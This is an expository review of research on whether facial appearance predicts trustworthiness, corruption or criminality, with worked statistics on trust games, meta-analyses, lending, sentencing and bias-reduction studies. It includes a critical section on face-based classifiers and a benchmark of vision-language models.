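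The convicted men looked worse on all five traits. The typical rater's corruptibility ratings were correct 55.6% of the time. A rating counted as correct if it was above the rater's own average for a convicted man, or below it for a man with a clean record. In a second experiment with 80 Californian officials, those who had broken campaign finance rules also looked more corruptible than those who hadn't.

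IFLScience's *People can spy a corrupt politician from just one facial feature* reported that people could tell corrupt politicians from clean ones almost 70% of the time. That figure probably describes the raters' combined judgment. Corruptibility ratings averaged across 82 raters had a reliability of .81, which implies that two raters' scores correlated at only about .05. At that level of agreement, if private tastes are unrelated to corruption, 82 people who are each right 55.6% of the time would be right 70% to 75% of the time when their ratings are averaged, but a voter looking at a poster has only a single rater's accuracy.

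Rule and colleagues had found no comparable difference among executives, but with only 30 faces they could have missed one. The finding that convicted officials look more corruptible has at least four possible explanations.

Newspapers might choose unflattering pictures of a politician in trouble, and 23% of the photographs came from news articles. Lin therefore repeated the analysis with only the 45 officials whose pictures came from government or campaign websites. In this smaller set, a face rated one standard deviation more corruptible had 1.27 times the odds of belonging to a convicted man, compared with 1.26 times in the full set. The odds ratio fell to 1.19 when Lin instead left out the convicted men whose pictures had no known date and might have been taken after their conviction. Biased photographs seem to explain part of the link between looking corruptible and being convicted,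 but not all of it.

Corruptible-looking officials may get caught more often. Suppose that 500 officials look corruptible and 500 don't, and that 50 in each group take bribes. If investigators catch 20 of the bribe-takers who look corruptible and 10 of the others, two-thirds of the convicted officials will have corruptible faces. Someone judging equal numbers of convicted and clean officials by looks alone would be right about 59% of the time. That is better than the typical rater did, even though appearance has no relation to bribery in this example.

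The example assumes that investigators, prosecutors or jurors react to faces as the raters did. Flowe (2012), *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions*, gives some reason to think they might. It found that faces people judged to look criminal also struck them as less trustworthy and more dominant, in mug shots and in photographs taken under controlled conditions.

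Officials who look corruptible may also receive more bribe offers. A contractor who wants to bribe someone has to guess who will accept, and may go by appearance. If every official accepted one bribe in ten, those offered twice as many would take twice as many. Their faces would then predict corruption, even though they were no easier to corrupt than anyone else.

The last possibility is that men with these faces really are more willing to take a bribe. In their fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues altered photographs and found that the width of a face affected how corruptible it looked, but this doesn't show that men with wide faces are more corrupt. Large studies have not found a link between facial width and people's own reports of their behavior.

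Conviction records can't separate the last three explanations, because they include only officials who received an offer, accepted it and got caught. Random audits of officials would remove most of the effect of who gets investigated. To separate willingness from opportunity, researchers would also need to know how many offers each official turned down.

### Algorithms trained on faces

People may miss information in a face because they pay attention to the wrong things, such as a faint resemblance to a smile. A computer can search for any pattern that separates two groups. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they counted as criminals. Their best classifier, a neural network, classified 89.5% of the men correctly. Labeling every man a noncriminal would have been correct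 for 61%.

But Wu and Zhang collected the noncriminals' photographs from the internet, while the criminals' photographs came from police departments and published notices about wanted suspects. A neural network can use any consistent difference between the two collections, including lighting, image compression or the occasion for which the picture was taken, and its score then measures how well it identifies a photograph's source.

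Facial expression could also have helped the classifier. Wu and Zhang reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips and a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) pointed out that smiling flattens the upper lip and widens this angle by spreading the corners of the mouth. The classifier may therefore have learned that men look more relaxed in pictures they put online than in those released by the police. A fair test would need pictures of both groups taken by the same people for the same purpose, before anyone had been arrested.

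Even if the score were genuine, the classifier would be little use for picking out criminals. If 10 of 1,000 men were criminals, a classifier that is right 89.5% of the time about both groups would flag about 9 of the criminals and 104 of the other men, so more than nine in ten of the men it flagged would be innocent.

Later work has concentrated on personality. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on photographs and questionnaires from about 12,000 volunteers. The networks' predictions correlated at about .24 with self-reported personality. The volunteers supplied their own photographs, so the predictions could reflect how people with different personalities present themselves as well as their facial features.

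Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, applied this kind of software to photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates and found that its scores predicted their pay and seniority. But pay depends partly on how employers react to a face, so software could predict it just by learning which faces employers like, without detecting anything about how a person works.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, will often judge someone's character from a photograph, so this no longer requires a special classifier. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight of these models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked each model the same 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. One question was whether the person looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. When a face couldn't support an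 answer, the researchers counted only "Cannot tell" as sound. When the question gave the relevant facts, such as a job candidate's qualifications, they counted the answer that followed from those facts as sound.

| Model | Sound answers, all questions | Sound answers, legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 84.3% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 86.4% |
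| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 45.7% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 7.0% |

The benchmark measures whether models decline to judge, and it has no record of how the people in the photographs behaved. A model can score low without accusing anyone, because it gets no credit for answering "No" when asked whether a stranger is a security threat, even though that answer is nearly always true. Errors that accuse someone are more worrying, and some models made them less often than their soundness scores might suggest. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave the unfavourable answer to hiring questions for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women.

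Apart from GPT-5.2, the models were fairly small, with openly available weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. A model that chooses "Cannot tell" from a list also sometimes still judges people by their appearance when it writes freely. Khazaie and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as whether the person looked like a threat and why, and had another language model check the replies for bias based on appearance. It flagged 9.5% of InternVL3's replies to the legal questions and 2.5% of GPT-5.2's.

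## Pooled results: how much a face tells you

Studies of games and cheating conflict partly because most used so few faces. If the true correlation between looks and conduct is .14, a study with 46 faces, the number in Rule and colleagues' cheating test, would find a statistically significant link only about 15% of the time. A researcher would need about 400 faces to have an 80% chance of finding it.

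A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest kind, a study's weight is roughly proportional to its size. If one study finds a correlation of .30 with 40 faces and another finds .05 with 160, the plain average is .175 but the weighted average is .10. Combining studies reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake that many of them share, such as comparing mug shots with press photographs.

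### Two meta-analyses on different scales

Foo and colleagues published two meta-analyses online in October 2021. For face-level accuracy, they found a correlation of .14 between perceived and actual trustworthiness. For perceiver-level accuracy, or how far judges beat chance, they found an effect of .27, also expressed as a correlation. Both were statistically significant.

The two numbers are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that one person judging alone does nearly twice as well as the average of a whole panel. One common way to turn a perceiver-level result into a correlation is to compare the average judge's lead over chance with the spread of scores between judges. On that scale, .27 means that the average judge beats chance by about 0.28 standard deviations.

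The percentage of correct answers this represents depends on the length of the test. If judges make ten yes-or-no decisions each, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a lead of 0.28 standard deviations over chance means about 54% correct. If they make 100 decisions each, the standard deviation is only 5 points, and the same lead means about 51%.

The face-level result gives a better idea of how well one judge can do. If two raters' scores correlate at .25 and the average score from a panel of 30 correlates with behavior at .14, a single rater's scores would correlate with behavior at only about .07, assuming that raters' individual tastes are unrelated to conduct.

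Perceiver-level accuracy was also higher for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for agreeableness, criminality, financial reciprocity and honesty. Lenders and employers mostly care about honesty and reciprocity, so the average of .27 probably overstates accuracy for the judgments people would most like to make from faces. For example, if a third of the results concerned aggressiveness or unfaithfulness and averaged .45, the rest would average .18.

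Aggressiveness may be easier to judge because it differs greatly between easily recognized groups, such as young men and old women. Even the stronger result for unfaithfulness is modest. *Impressions of sexual unfaithfulness and their accuracy show a degree of universality* describes people's accuracy in judging opposite-sex faces as very small, though above chance.

### Biases in the literature

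Foo and colleagues also mapped the research and found several potential biases. Most studies were Western, so the pooled correlations may not apply to people elsewhere. Research groups paid little attention to each other's work, and many reports were unclear.

The lack of contact between groups matters because a result is more convincing when a separate laboratory finds it with its own photographs. A meta-analysis that treated five studies of the same 60 faces as independent would count 300 faces and make any peculiarity of those 60 look like a general fact.

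Journals may also prefer positive results. With 46 faces, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .14 and only significant positive results got published, every published study of that size would report at least twice the true figure. Journals are clearly not that strict, since Rule and colleagues and several economists published null results, but even a weaker preference would raise a pooled estimate.

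Foo and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility". Sutherland and Young (Sutherland also worked on the meta-analyses) call everyday use of facial impressions problematic for the same reason. Over and Cook go further in a later review, calling first impressions "rarely accurate".

### Results since the meta-analyses

Siuda, Schloesser and Fetchenhauer (2022), in *Do We Know Whom to Trust?*, reviewed the evidence on trustworthiness specifically and called it mixed. They found only limited evidence that people can judge trustworthiness from neutral photographs. Accuracy improved when the judge and the stranger interacted, when the material resembled a face-to-face meeting, and when it contained cues to the stranger's trustworthiness. Sparks and colleagues likewise found that people made better predictions after conversation.

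Most newer experiments with photographs, including the Zurich experiment by Jaeger and colleagues and the one by Lohse and colleagues, have found little or no link between how trustworthy people look and how they behave. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* reports that people who looked generous or trustworthy were no more likely to act that way. Partners treated happy-looking and attractive people more kindly, but those people were not kinder themselves in any of the ten situations tested.

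A small null result hardly changes a pooled estimate. Suppose the .14 came from 1,000 faces. Adding Zurich's 31 faces with a correlation of zero would lower it only to about .136, and halving it would take another 1,000 faces with no correlation. The null results also come mostly from games about money, where Foo and colleagues had already found weaker accuracy than for aggressiveness. They are a reason to expect below-average accuracy in such games, but they don't show that the average is wrong.

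*Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (Schniter and Shields, 2024) reports a positive result. But Schniter and Shields considered descriptions and past behavior as well as appearance. How a stranger behaved last time is much better evidence than a face, so success with that kind of information can't be credited to photographs.

### What a correlation of .14 is worth

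Squaring .14 gives .02, so differences in how trustworthy people look would account for about 2% of the variance in how they behave. The amounts that trustees in Zurich returned had a standard deviation of about 7 francs. If the correlation there were .14, a person who looked one standard deviation more trustworthy than another would return about 1 franc more on average, out of a possible 30.

We can also turn the correlation into a probability. If looks and conduct both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, the chance that a person who looks more trustworthy than the median also behaves better than the median is:

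probability = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* at .14, this is about 54.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The formula comes from comparing two angles. Treat conduct as a mixture of a person's looks and everything else that affects it, with the two independent of each other and each scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

conduct = .14 × looks + .99 × everything else

If we plot looks along the horizontal axis and everything else along the vertical axis, the points spread equally in all directions from the center, because both follow bell curves. People who look better than the median fill the right half of the plot, which spans 180 degrees. People who behave better than the median fill another half, rotated about 82 degrees from the first, the angle whose cosine is .14. The two halves overlap across about 98 degrees, which is about 54.5% of 180.

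Someone who always picks the stranger with the higher average trustworthiness rating from a panel would pick the better-behaved of two random people the same 54.5% of the time. A single judge, whose ratings correlate with behavior at .07, would be right about 52% of the time.

More extreme faces are somewhat more informative. Among the tenth of people who look most trustworthy, about 60% would behave better than the median and about 40% would behave worse.

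### When most people reciprocate

In these calculations, half the people count as well-behaved by definition. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger usually faces a different base rate. Suppose 70% of partners reciprocate, and a judge is right 55% of the time about those who do and 55% of the time about those who don't. If she meets 1,000 partners, her impressions will divide them like this:

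| | Reciprocate | Don't reciprocate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good impression | 385 | 135 | 520 |
| Bad impression | 315 | 165 | 480 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 520 partners who make a good impression, 385 reciprocate, or 74%. Of the 480 who make a bad impression, 315 reciprocate, or about 66%, so most of the people she finds untrustworthy would have treated her fairly. Her impression therefore moves the chance of reciprocation about four percentage points up or down from the overall 70%.

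A judge who follows her impressions will guess correctly 55% of the time, but she would be right 70% of the time if she always guessed "will reciprocate", because 70% of partners do. A bad impression should change her guess only if it lowers the chance of reciprocation below 50%. With a 70% base rate, that requires her impressions to be right more than 70% of the time, both for partners who reciprocate and for those who don't. If they are right 55% of the time for each type, they can improve her guesses only when the base rate is between 45% and 55%.

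When money is at stake, the best decision also depends on what she can gain or lose. She should trust a partner if:

chance of reciprocation > loss / (loss + gain)

Suppose she can send 10 francs, as in Zurich, and loses all of it if the partner doesn't reciprocate. If partners who reciprocate return 20 francs, she gains 10 from each, so she should trust anyone whose chance of reciprocating is above 50%. If they return only 14 francs, she gains 4, and the threshold rises to 71%. The table shows her total profit or loss from the 1,000 partners under three policies.

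| Francs returned by those who reciprocate | Chance needed | Trust everyone | Trust nobody | Follow impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | +4,000 | 0 | +2,500 |
| 14 | 71% | −200 | 0 | +190 |
| 12 | 83% | −1,600 | 0 | −580 |

Following her impressions is the best policy only in the middle row, because 71% lies between the 66% chance after a bad impression and the 74% chance after a good one. In the top row, even partners who look bad are worth trusting, so turning them away costs her 1,500 francs. Partners in the bottom row are too risky even if they look good.

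With a 10-franc stake, judging partners by their faces helps only if those who reciprocate return between about 13.5 and 15.2 francs. Even at the best point in that range, it earns only about 0.3 francs more per partner than ignoring faces.

The judge also needs a rough idea of the base rate to know whether she is in that range, and the players in Zurich didn't have one.

### People given a face neglect the base rate

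Real judges could do better than the one in the example if they combined the face with what they know about people in general. Olivola and Todorov (2010) tested whether they do this in two studies, which Todorov and colleagues describe. In the first, people guessed characteristics of strangers, such as sexual orientation and drug use. Those who saw photographs generally did worse than those who relied only on their knowledge of which answer was more common. The photographs reduced accuracy most when one answer was much more common than the other.

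The second study controlled the base rate. Participants saw photographs of American politicians and guessed whether each was a Republican or a Democrat. The share of Republicans ranged from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 points, and Olivola and Todorov told half the participants the share. Someone told to expect 90% Republicans could be right 90% of the time by answering "Republican" to every picture. Participants fell far short of that and beat the base rate only when the parties were evenly represented.

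If a judge is right 55% of the time about each party and 90% of the politicians are Republicans, a politician with a Democratic-looking face still has about an 88% chance of being a Republican, so the best answer is still "Republican". Participants may have felt that giving the same answer to every picture defeated the purpose of the exercise, so they might pay more attention to the base rate in ordinary life. Neither study tested trustworthiness, but the same arithmetic applies to any characteristic.

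Even the small accuracy found in such studies may come from obvious facts such as a person's gender, ethnicity and age. In a separate study of rival candidates, Olivola and colleagues found that people correctly picked the Republican from a pair of faces 56% of the time. Republican candidates were more likely than their rivals to be male, white and older. Among pairs of the same gender and ethnicity who were less than 25 years apart in age, accuracy fell to 50.7%, no better than chance. Simple rules based only on gender, ethnicity and age, with a random choice when those didn't differ, were far more accurate than the human judges.

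Todorov and colleagues cite several studies in which people didn't know when to trust their impressions of faces. In one, participants tried to tell business, military, political and sports leaders apart by their faces. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, across both judgments and participants. So even if some impressions are accurate, advising people to rely on a face only when the impression is strong would probably not help much.

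### The dispute over the kernel of truth

Even a link between faces and behavior that is too weak to use can tell us something about how people work. In *Face-ism and kernels of truth in facial inferences*, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2015) argued that even slight accuracy is of theoretical interest and deserves study. In *Response to Bonnefon et al. Limited 'kernels of truth' in facial inferences*, published in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Todorov, Funk and Olivola (2015) replied that the evidence for accuracy was limited.

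The theoretical case for a link between faces and honesty is stronger than a correlation of .14 suggests. Each study usually compares one photograph with one measure of conduct, and both are imperfect samples of the person. Suppose a person's stable appearance accounts for half the variance in ratings of a single photograph, and lasting honesty accounts for half the variance in a single act. A correlation of .14 would then imply a correlation of .28 between stable appearance and lasting honesty, which would be a substantial finding about human nature and would need explaining.

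The larger correlation wouldn't help someone at the door with a stranger, though. She sees him once and cares what he does next, so her judgment is subject to the same noise that lowers the correlation in studies, and her odds of being right still depend on the .14 correlation.

The size of the correlation also doesn't show what causes it. The same biology might shape both faces and characters, people might become as trustworthy as others treat them, honest people might choose friendlier pictures, or looks and conduct might both differ between men and women. Bonnefon and colleagues propose that people have an automatic ability to detect trustworthiness. A positive average correlation isn't enough to support this theory, because the ability would also have to work on new faces and when all the people judged are of the same sex and similar age. The early game results did not recur with new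 photographs, which counts against the theory, though faces could still be slightly informative for another reason.

In *Trustworthiness perception at zero acquaintance* (2017), Bonnefon and colleagues argued that researchers shouldn't emphasize evidence of prejudice over evidence of accuracy when both are scant, and should hold both to the same standards. They drew on a book by Lee Jussim, a psychologist who argues that accuracy outweighs bias in how people see each other.

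This demand is fair because a study with 46 faces will usually miss a correlation of .14, so its null result can't establish that an impression is mere prejudice. But the same standard also weakens the early positive game studies, which reused photographs.

Using a weak cue a little is not a bias, so showing bias also requires testing whether people rely on faces more than the information in them justifies. The Zurich data allow a rough test. The trustworthy-looking versions of the faces averaged 0.36 points above the originals, and the untrustworthy-looking versions averaged 0.57 points below. If natural differences in appearance predicted returns with a correlation of .14, people who looked like the trustworthy versions would return about 7.6 francs on average, and people who looked like the untrustworthy versions about 5.5. A trustor needs 10 francs back to break even, so she should send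 money to neither group. But for students who expected an average return of about 10 francs, a gap of 2 francs would be worth acting on. Part of their mistake was therefore expecting too much back from trustees in general, which judging faces better would not have corrected.

Foo and colleagues have since answered part of the 2015 reply by showing some accuracy across the literature as a whole, but their results don't establish where it comes from. Researchers could narrow down the source by photographing several hundred people on several occasions under the same conditions, measuring each person's honesty more than once, and comparing only people of the same sex and similar age. Siuda and colleagues likewise recommend judging large sets of people and using statistical methods that account for many judgments of the same face. If the .14 correlation disappeared in such a study, it probably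 came from demographics and the choice of photographs. If it remained, researchers would still have to find out whether trustworthy-looking people were born with both the face and the honesty or became honest because others had always trusted them.

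## Decisions in the laboratory and the field: how much people rely on faces

If looks and conduct correlate at about .14, an impression of a face deserves a little weight when we know nothing else about someone, and much less when we know how they have behaved. Suppose half of all partners are fair and return money 80% of the time, while the other half are unfair and return it 40% of the time. Suppose also that a judge who sees only their faces is right about each kind 55% of the time. A partner who looks trustworthy to the judge then has a 55% chance of being fair, and one who looks untrustworthy has a 45% chance.

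If both partners have returned money four times out of four, the odds that each is fair go up 16-fold, because fair partners are twice as likely as unfair ones to return money each time. The chance that each is fair rises to about 95% for one and 93% for the other, and the gap between the two faces shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 2. Someone who still responds slightly to a face after seeing a good record may therefore be reasoning correctly, but a large response would be a mistake.

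### Faces beside a partner's record

In *Friend or foe*, van 't Wout and Sanfey (2008) measured how much participants relied on faces when they had no record of a partner's past behavior. They decided how much to invest with each of 79 hypothetical partners, whose faces had already been rated for trustworthiness. Participants invested more with partners who looked more trustworthy, although looks were unrelated to what the partners would return.

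The faces in that experiment also differed in hairstyle, glasses and direction of gaze, any of which could have influenced the players. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) removed these differences by using Oosterhof and Todorov's computer model to make a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version of each of 20 faces. Fifteen players, who could invest any part of 100 virtual pounds in each round, invested 42% more with the trustworthy-looking versions. When another 20 players had up to £5 at stake, the difference was 40%.

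In a further experiment, 52 players also saw a summary of how each partner had supposedly behaved in earlier games. The summaries clearly showed either a good or a bad history of returning money.

| What differed between partners | Average invested, worse version | Average invested, better version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, with no record shown | 43.7 | 61.9 | 18.2 |
| Face, with a record shown | 42.4 | 45.2 | 2.8 |
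| Record | 20.7 | 67.4 | 46.7 |

The record affected how much money players invested about 17 times as much as the face did. Seeing the record also reduced the effect of the face by about 85%, slightly more than the 80% drop (from 10 points to 2) in the invented example. Rezlescu and colleagues argue that players should have ignored the faces, which is right if faces carry no information. But if the players believed faces were a weak clue, they reduced their reliance on them by about the right amount.

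The 42% also overstates the advantage of an ordinary trustworthy-looking person. The two versions of each face were six standard deviations apart on the model's scale, whereas two people picked at random differ by about 1.1 on average. But real records are often mixed or incomplete, so faces could matter more than they did with these clear summaries.

### Learning from a partner's behavior

People usually learn how someone behaves by dealing with them. In *Seeing is believing*, Chang and colleagues (2010) had participants play 15 rounds of an investment game with the same partner. According to Rezlescu and colleagues, players came to invest more in partners who returned money, and the partner's face had no significant overall effect. But among partners who returned money, those who looked trustworthy still received more.

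Chang and colleagues used learning models to explain how the first impression and later experience combine. In the simplest model of this kind, a player starts with an expectation based on the face and corrects it after every round:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the partner returns money and 0 if not. With a learning rate of .2, each round removes a fifth of the starting point's remaining influence. If two partners behave identically but one starts 20 percentage points ahead because of a more trustworthy-looking face, the gap falls to about 7 points after five rounds and to less than 1 point after 15.

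A face's influence lasts longer if it also affects how people learn. Suppose a player has a learning rate of .3 for outcomes that fit the partner's face and .1 for outcomes that don't. Two partners, one who looks trustworthy and one who looks untrustworthy, each return money half the time. The player's expectation that the trustworthy-looking partner will return money will settle around 75%, because each return counts for more than each betrayal. Her expectation for the other partner will settle around 25%, and the gap will remain however many more rounds she plays.

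Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *The Joint Effect and Mechanism of Facial Trustworthiness and Social Value Orientation*, compared 12 models of how players learn in a repeated trust game. In the model that fitted best, the learning rate depended on whether the partner's behavior matched how trustworthy their face looked. The face also had a lasting influence on what players learned.

However, players who generally cared about other people's gains kept trusting the trustworthy-looking partners more, regardless of how often partners repaid them. More selfish players trusted the untrustworthy-looking partners more when partners usually repaid, and the trustworthy-looking ones more when partners seldom repaid. The model doesn't explain this difference, because its learning rates and its measure of the face's influence did not differ significantly between the two groups.

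Experience corrected the first impression more fully in *Children’s Dynamic Use of Face- and Behavior-Based Cues*, which compared 42 children aged 8 to 10 with 41 adults. The children first invested more with trustworthy-looking partners, but by the end of the game they based their investments on what partners had returned. The adults' decisions followed a similar pattern.

### Faces beside a partner's incentives

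A trustor can also predict what a partner will do from how much the partner stands to gain by keeping the money. Jaeger (2020), in *Facial Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis, includes experiments published with colleagues in 2019 that pitted this cue against the face. The partner's *temptation* was defined as:

temptation = (payoff from betrayal − payoff from reciprocating) / payoff from betrayal

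A partner who gets 15 points for reciprocating and 30 for betrayal has a temptation of .5. Temptation predicts whether trustees betray, and people seem to know this. When participants could see either their partner's payoffs or a photograph, 78.6% chose the payoffs. But people given both relied on the face as well as the payoffs.

So a belief that nothing else is more informative doesn't explain why most people use faces. Jaeger contrasts that explanation with another, that people take in a face so quickly and easily that it affects their decision even when they have a better cue. These experiments didn't give players a record of their partner's past behavior, so they can't show whether experience would have weakened the face's influence.

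### Loans between strangers

Lenders on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another, could see a borrower's financial details as well as any photograph the borrower had posted. For *Trust and Credit* (2012), Duarte, Siegel and Young had other people rate how trustworthy the borrowers looked in their photographs. Those who looked more trustworthy were more likely to get a loan. They also had better credit scores and defaulted less often.

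The result on defaults is some of the best field evidence that people who look trustworthy are somewhat more trustworthy, because repaying a loan is a practical test that costs the borrower money. But the borrowers chose their own pictures, and Rezlescu and colleagues note that photographs in studies of online lending often showed more than a face, so it isn't clear what lenders responded to. A borrower with a good income may look trustworthy because he is photographed in a suit outside a well-kept house, and may repay the loan because he can afford to.

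Lenders' reactions could also create a link between looks and default. On a three-year loan of $5,000, the monthly payment is about $161 at 10% interest and $186 at 20%. If lenders demand the higher rate from people who look untrustworthy, some of those borrowers will default because the payments are larger. A fair test of whether looks predict default has to compare borrowers who pay the same interest rate.

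Even if faces help to predict repayment, lenders may give them too much weight. Suppose lenders charge untrustworthy-looking borrowers 4 percentage points more interest, but these borrowers' extra risk of default costs lenders only 1 point. Lenders then earn 3 points more on these loans than on others. Researchers can therefore test for overreaction by checking whether loans to untrustworthy-looking borrowers are more profitable than other loans.

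### Hosts and their photographs

Airbnb guests choose a stranger's home partly from a profile that includes the host's photograph. If guests prefer hosts who look trustworthy, those hosts can charge more for a similar apartment, so researchers can estimate the value of a trustworthy face by comparing prices. *Trust and reputation in the sharing economy* (Ert, Fleischer and Magen, 2016) made this comparison for listings in Stockholm. Hosts who looked more trustworthy charged higher prices, but hosts' review scores had no effect on price.

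Ert and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they varied the review scores, and both the reviews and the photograph affected people's choices. But if nearly every host has an excellent score, the score can't explain why one apartment costs more than another, even if guests care about reviews. People can rely on a good record instead of a face only if records differ from one person to the next.

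The price difference did not appear in a replication in Jaeger's thesis, which covered about 1,000 listings in New York. More attractive hosts charged higher prices there, but more trustworthy-looking hosts did not. Attractive faces usually look trustworthy too, so the Stockholm result could have come partly from attractiveness. It could also have come from some difference between the two cities.

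Prices are also an indirect measure of what guests want, because hosts set them. A host who puts effort into a portrait may also put effort into the apartment, and researchers can control for size, location and reviews but not for everything a guest notices in the pictures. With such controls, Jaeger and Sleegers (2023) found that white hosts charged 2.7% more than other hosts across almost 100,000 listings in 14 countries. Jaeger and Efendić (2025), in *The Cost of Anonymity in the Sharing Economy*, cite this as evidence that some guests discriminate by race, which photographs also allow them to do.

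People rely even on cartoon avatars when deciding whom to trust. Machneva, Evans and Stavrova (2021), in *Consensus and (lack of) accuracy in perceptions of avatar trustworthiness*, asked people to design cartoon avatars of themselves and decide how much they would return in a trust game. Another 315 people then judged 360 of these avatars. These raters largely agreed about which avatars looked trustworthy and were more willing to send money to their owners, but those owners returned no more than the others did.

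### Death sentences in Florida

In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2015) compared photographs of 742 people convicted of murder in Florida, half of them sentenced to death and half to life in prison. Raters found that those sentenced to death looked less trustworthy. Since all of them had been convicted of murder, how trustworthy they looked should not have affected which sentence they received.

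A study of 742 faces has a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as .10, so a statistically significant difference may be small. The difference could also have causes other than the jury's reaction to a face. People who committed crueler murders may look more hostile in photographs. If a photograph was taken after the trial, a person facing execution may look grimmer because of the sentence.

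Wilson and Rule therefore looked at people who had been convicted and later exonerated. Again, those sentenced to death looked less trustworthy than those sentenced to life in prison. These people were innocent, so the difference can't be explained by murderers with worse characters having less trustworthy faces. But this group was much smaller than the first, and the crimes they were convicted of may have differed in severity. The comparison makes it more likely that faces influenced the sentences, but only an experiment that changes the face and keeps the case the same can isolate that influence.

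### Do people know when they are right?

Relying on faces would do less harm if people knew which of their impressions to trust. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time about one face in ten and no better than chance about the rest. They would be right only 53% of the time overall, but if they knew which faces they judged well, they could act only on those impressions and be right 80% of the time. Psychologists call the ability to tell which of one's impressions are accurate *meta-accuracy*, or accuracy awareness.

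*Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of whether people can tell when their impressions are accurate. In the first, 223 Dutch students each judged 20 women from neutral photographs on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 9. They could win prizes for accuracy and for well-placed confidence. The researchers compared the judgments with the women's own answers to a personality questionnaire.

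The students' judgments had no detectable relationship with the women's answers, although the students' confidence averaged 6.3 out of 9. They were no more accurate when they felt more confident, and confident students were no more accurate than hesitant ones (a correlation of −.02).

In the second study, 423 Americans saw 90 pairs of faces and picked the more extraverted person in each. They received 10 coins per pair, which they could keep or bet on their answer. A correct bet doubled the coins and a wrong one lost them. Participants were right 51.1% of the time, and no more often when they bet than when they didn't. On average they expected to be right 63% of the time, even though the researchers had reminded them that they would get about half right by guessing. About 84% overestimated their accuracy.

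Participants who bet on some pairs but not others ended with 912.6 coins on average, significantly more than the 900 expected from betting at random with 50% accuracy. Accuracy slightly above 50% could account for most of this gain, without any insight into when to bet. At 51.1% accuracy, each bet gains 0.22 coins on average, so the roughly 49 bets each participant made would have gained about 11 coins even if they had chosen at random when to bet.

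*The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft, also reported that students in the first study were more confident when their ratings were further from the women's true scores. This may have happened because confident people give extreme ratings. Suppose the true scores are 2, 3 and 4 equally often and a student can't tell the women apart. If he always answers 3, he is wrong by 0.67 points on average, but if he always answers 5, he is wrong by 2 points.

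Neither study covered trustworthiness, and people's own questionnaire answers are an imperfect standard. But confidence was no better a guide in the second Zurich study, which did cover trustworthiness.

### The belief that faces reveal character

Many people think they can judge a person's character from their face. In a survey that Jaeger and colleagues cite, 69% of American respondents and 47% of Japanese respondents said they could tell how kind a person is from their face. Some may have been thinking of smiles and other expressions, which do convey something about mood. But around half of Dutch students and American online workers still said they could learn something about a stranger's personality from a passport photograph.

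People rely on faces when deciding whom to trust, even though they think faces reveal sociability better than trustworthiness. In experiments in Jaeger's thesis, participants saw appearance as more relevant to judging sociability than to judging competence or morality, which includes trustworthiness. They also found a job applicant's photograph more useful when the employer was looking for a sociable person.

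In one of the trust games in the thesis, players who believed more strongly that faces reveal character relied more on how trustworthy a partner's face looked. This correlation doesn't show that the belief causes the reliance. People who react strongly to faces may come to believe that faces reveal character because of those reactions, in which case changing the belief would do little to change their decisions.

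### Attempts to reduce reliance on faces

In *Can we reduce facial biases?*, Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020) asked participants to read about criminal cases and decide whether each defendant was guilty. Participants convicted untrustworthy-looking defendants more often. In a study of nearly 1,000 people, the researchers taught some participants about the biasing effect of faces. Those participants became less likely to believe that faces reveal personality, but defendants' faces still influenced their verdicts.

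The researchers then asked another group of nearly 1,000 people for a verdict based only on the facts of the case, showed them the defendant's photograph, and let them revise the verdict. Most people kept their first verdict, which the face could not have influenced. But when people changed it, they usually moved in the direction the face suggested, and on average the procedure increased the bias. Asking for a second verdict right after showing the photograph may have made the photograph seem relevant.

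Training aimed at the impression itself has worked better. Chua and Freeman (2021), in *Facial Stereotype Bias Is Mitigated by Training*, trained people to associate faces with behavior that contradicted the stereotype, such as an untrustworthy-looking person acting honestly. Facial trustworthiness then influenced their later judgments less. An employer or a court would need to know how long the effect lasts, and whether trained people judge faces neutrally or start to distrust those who look honest.

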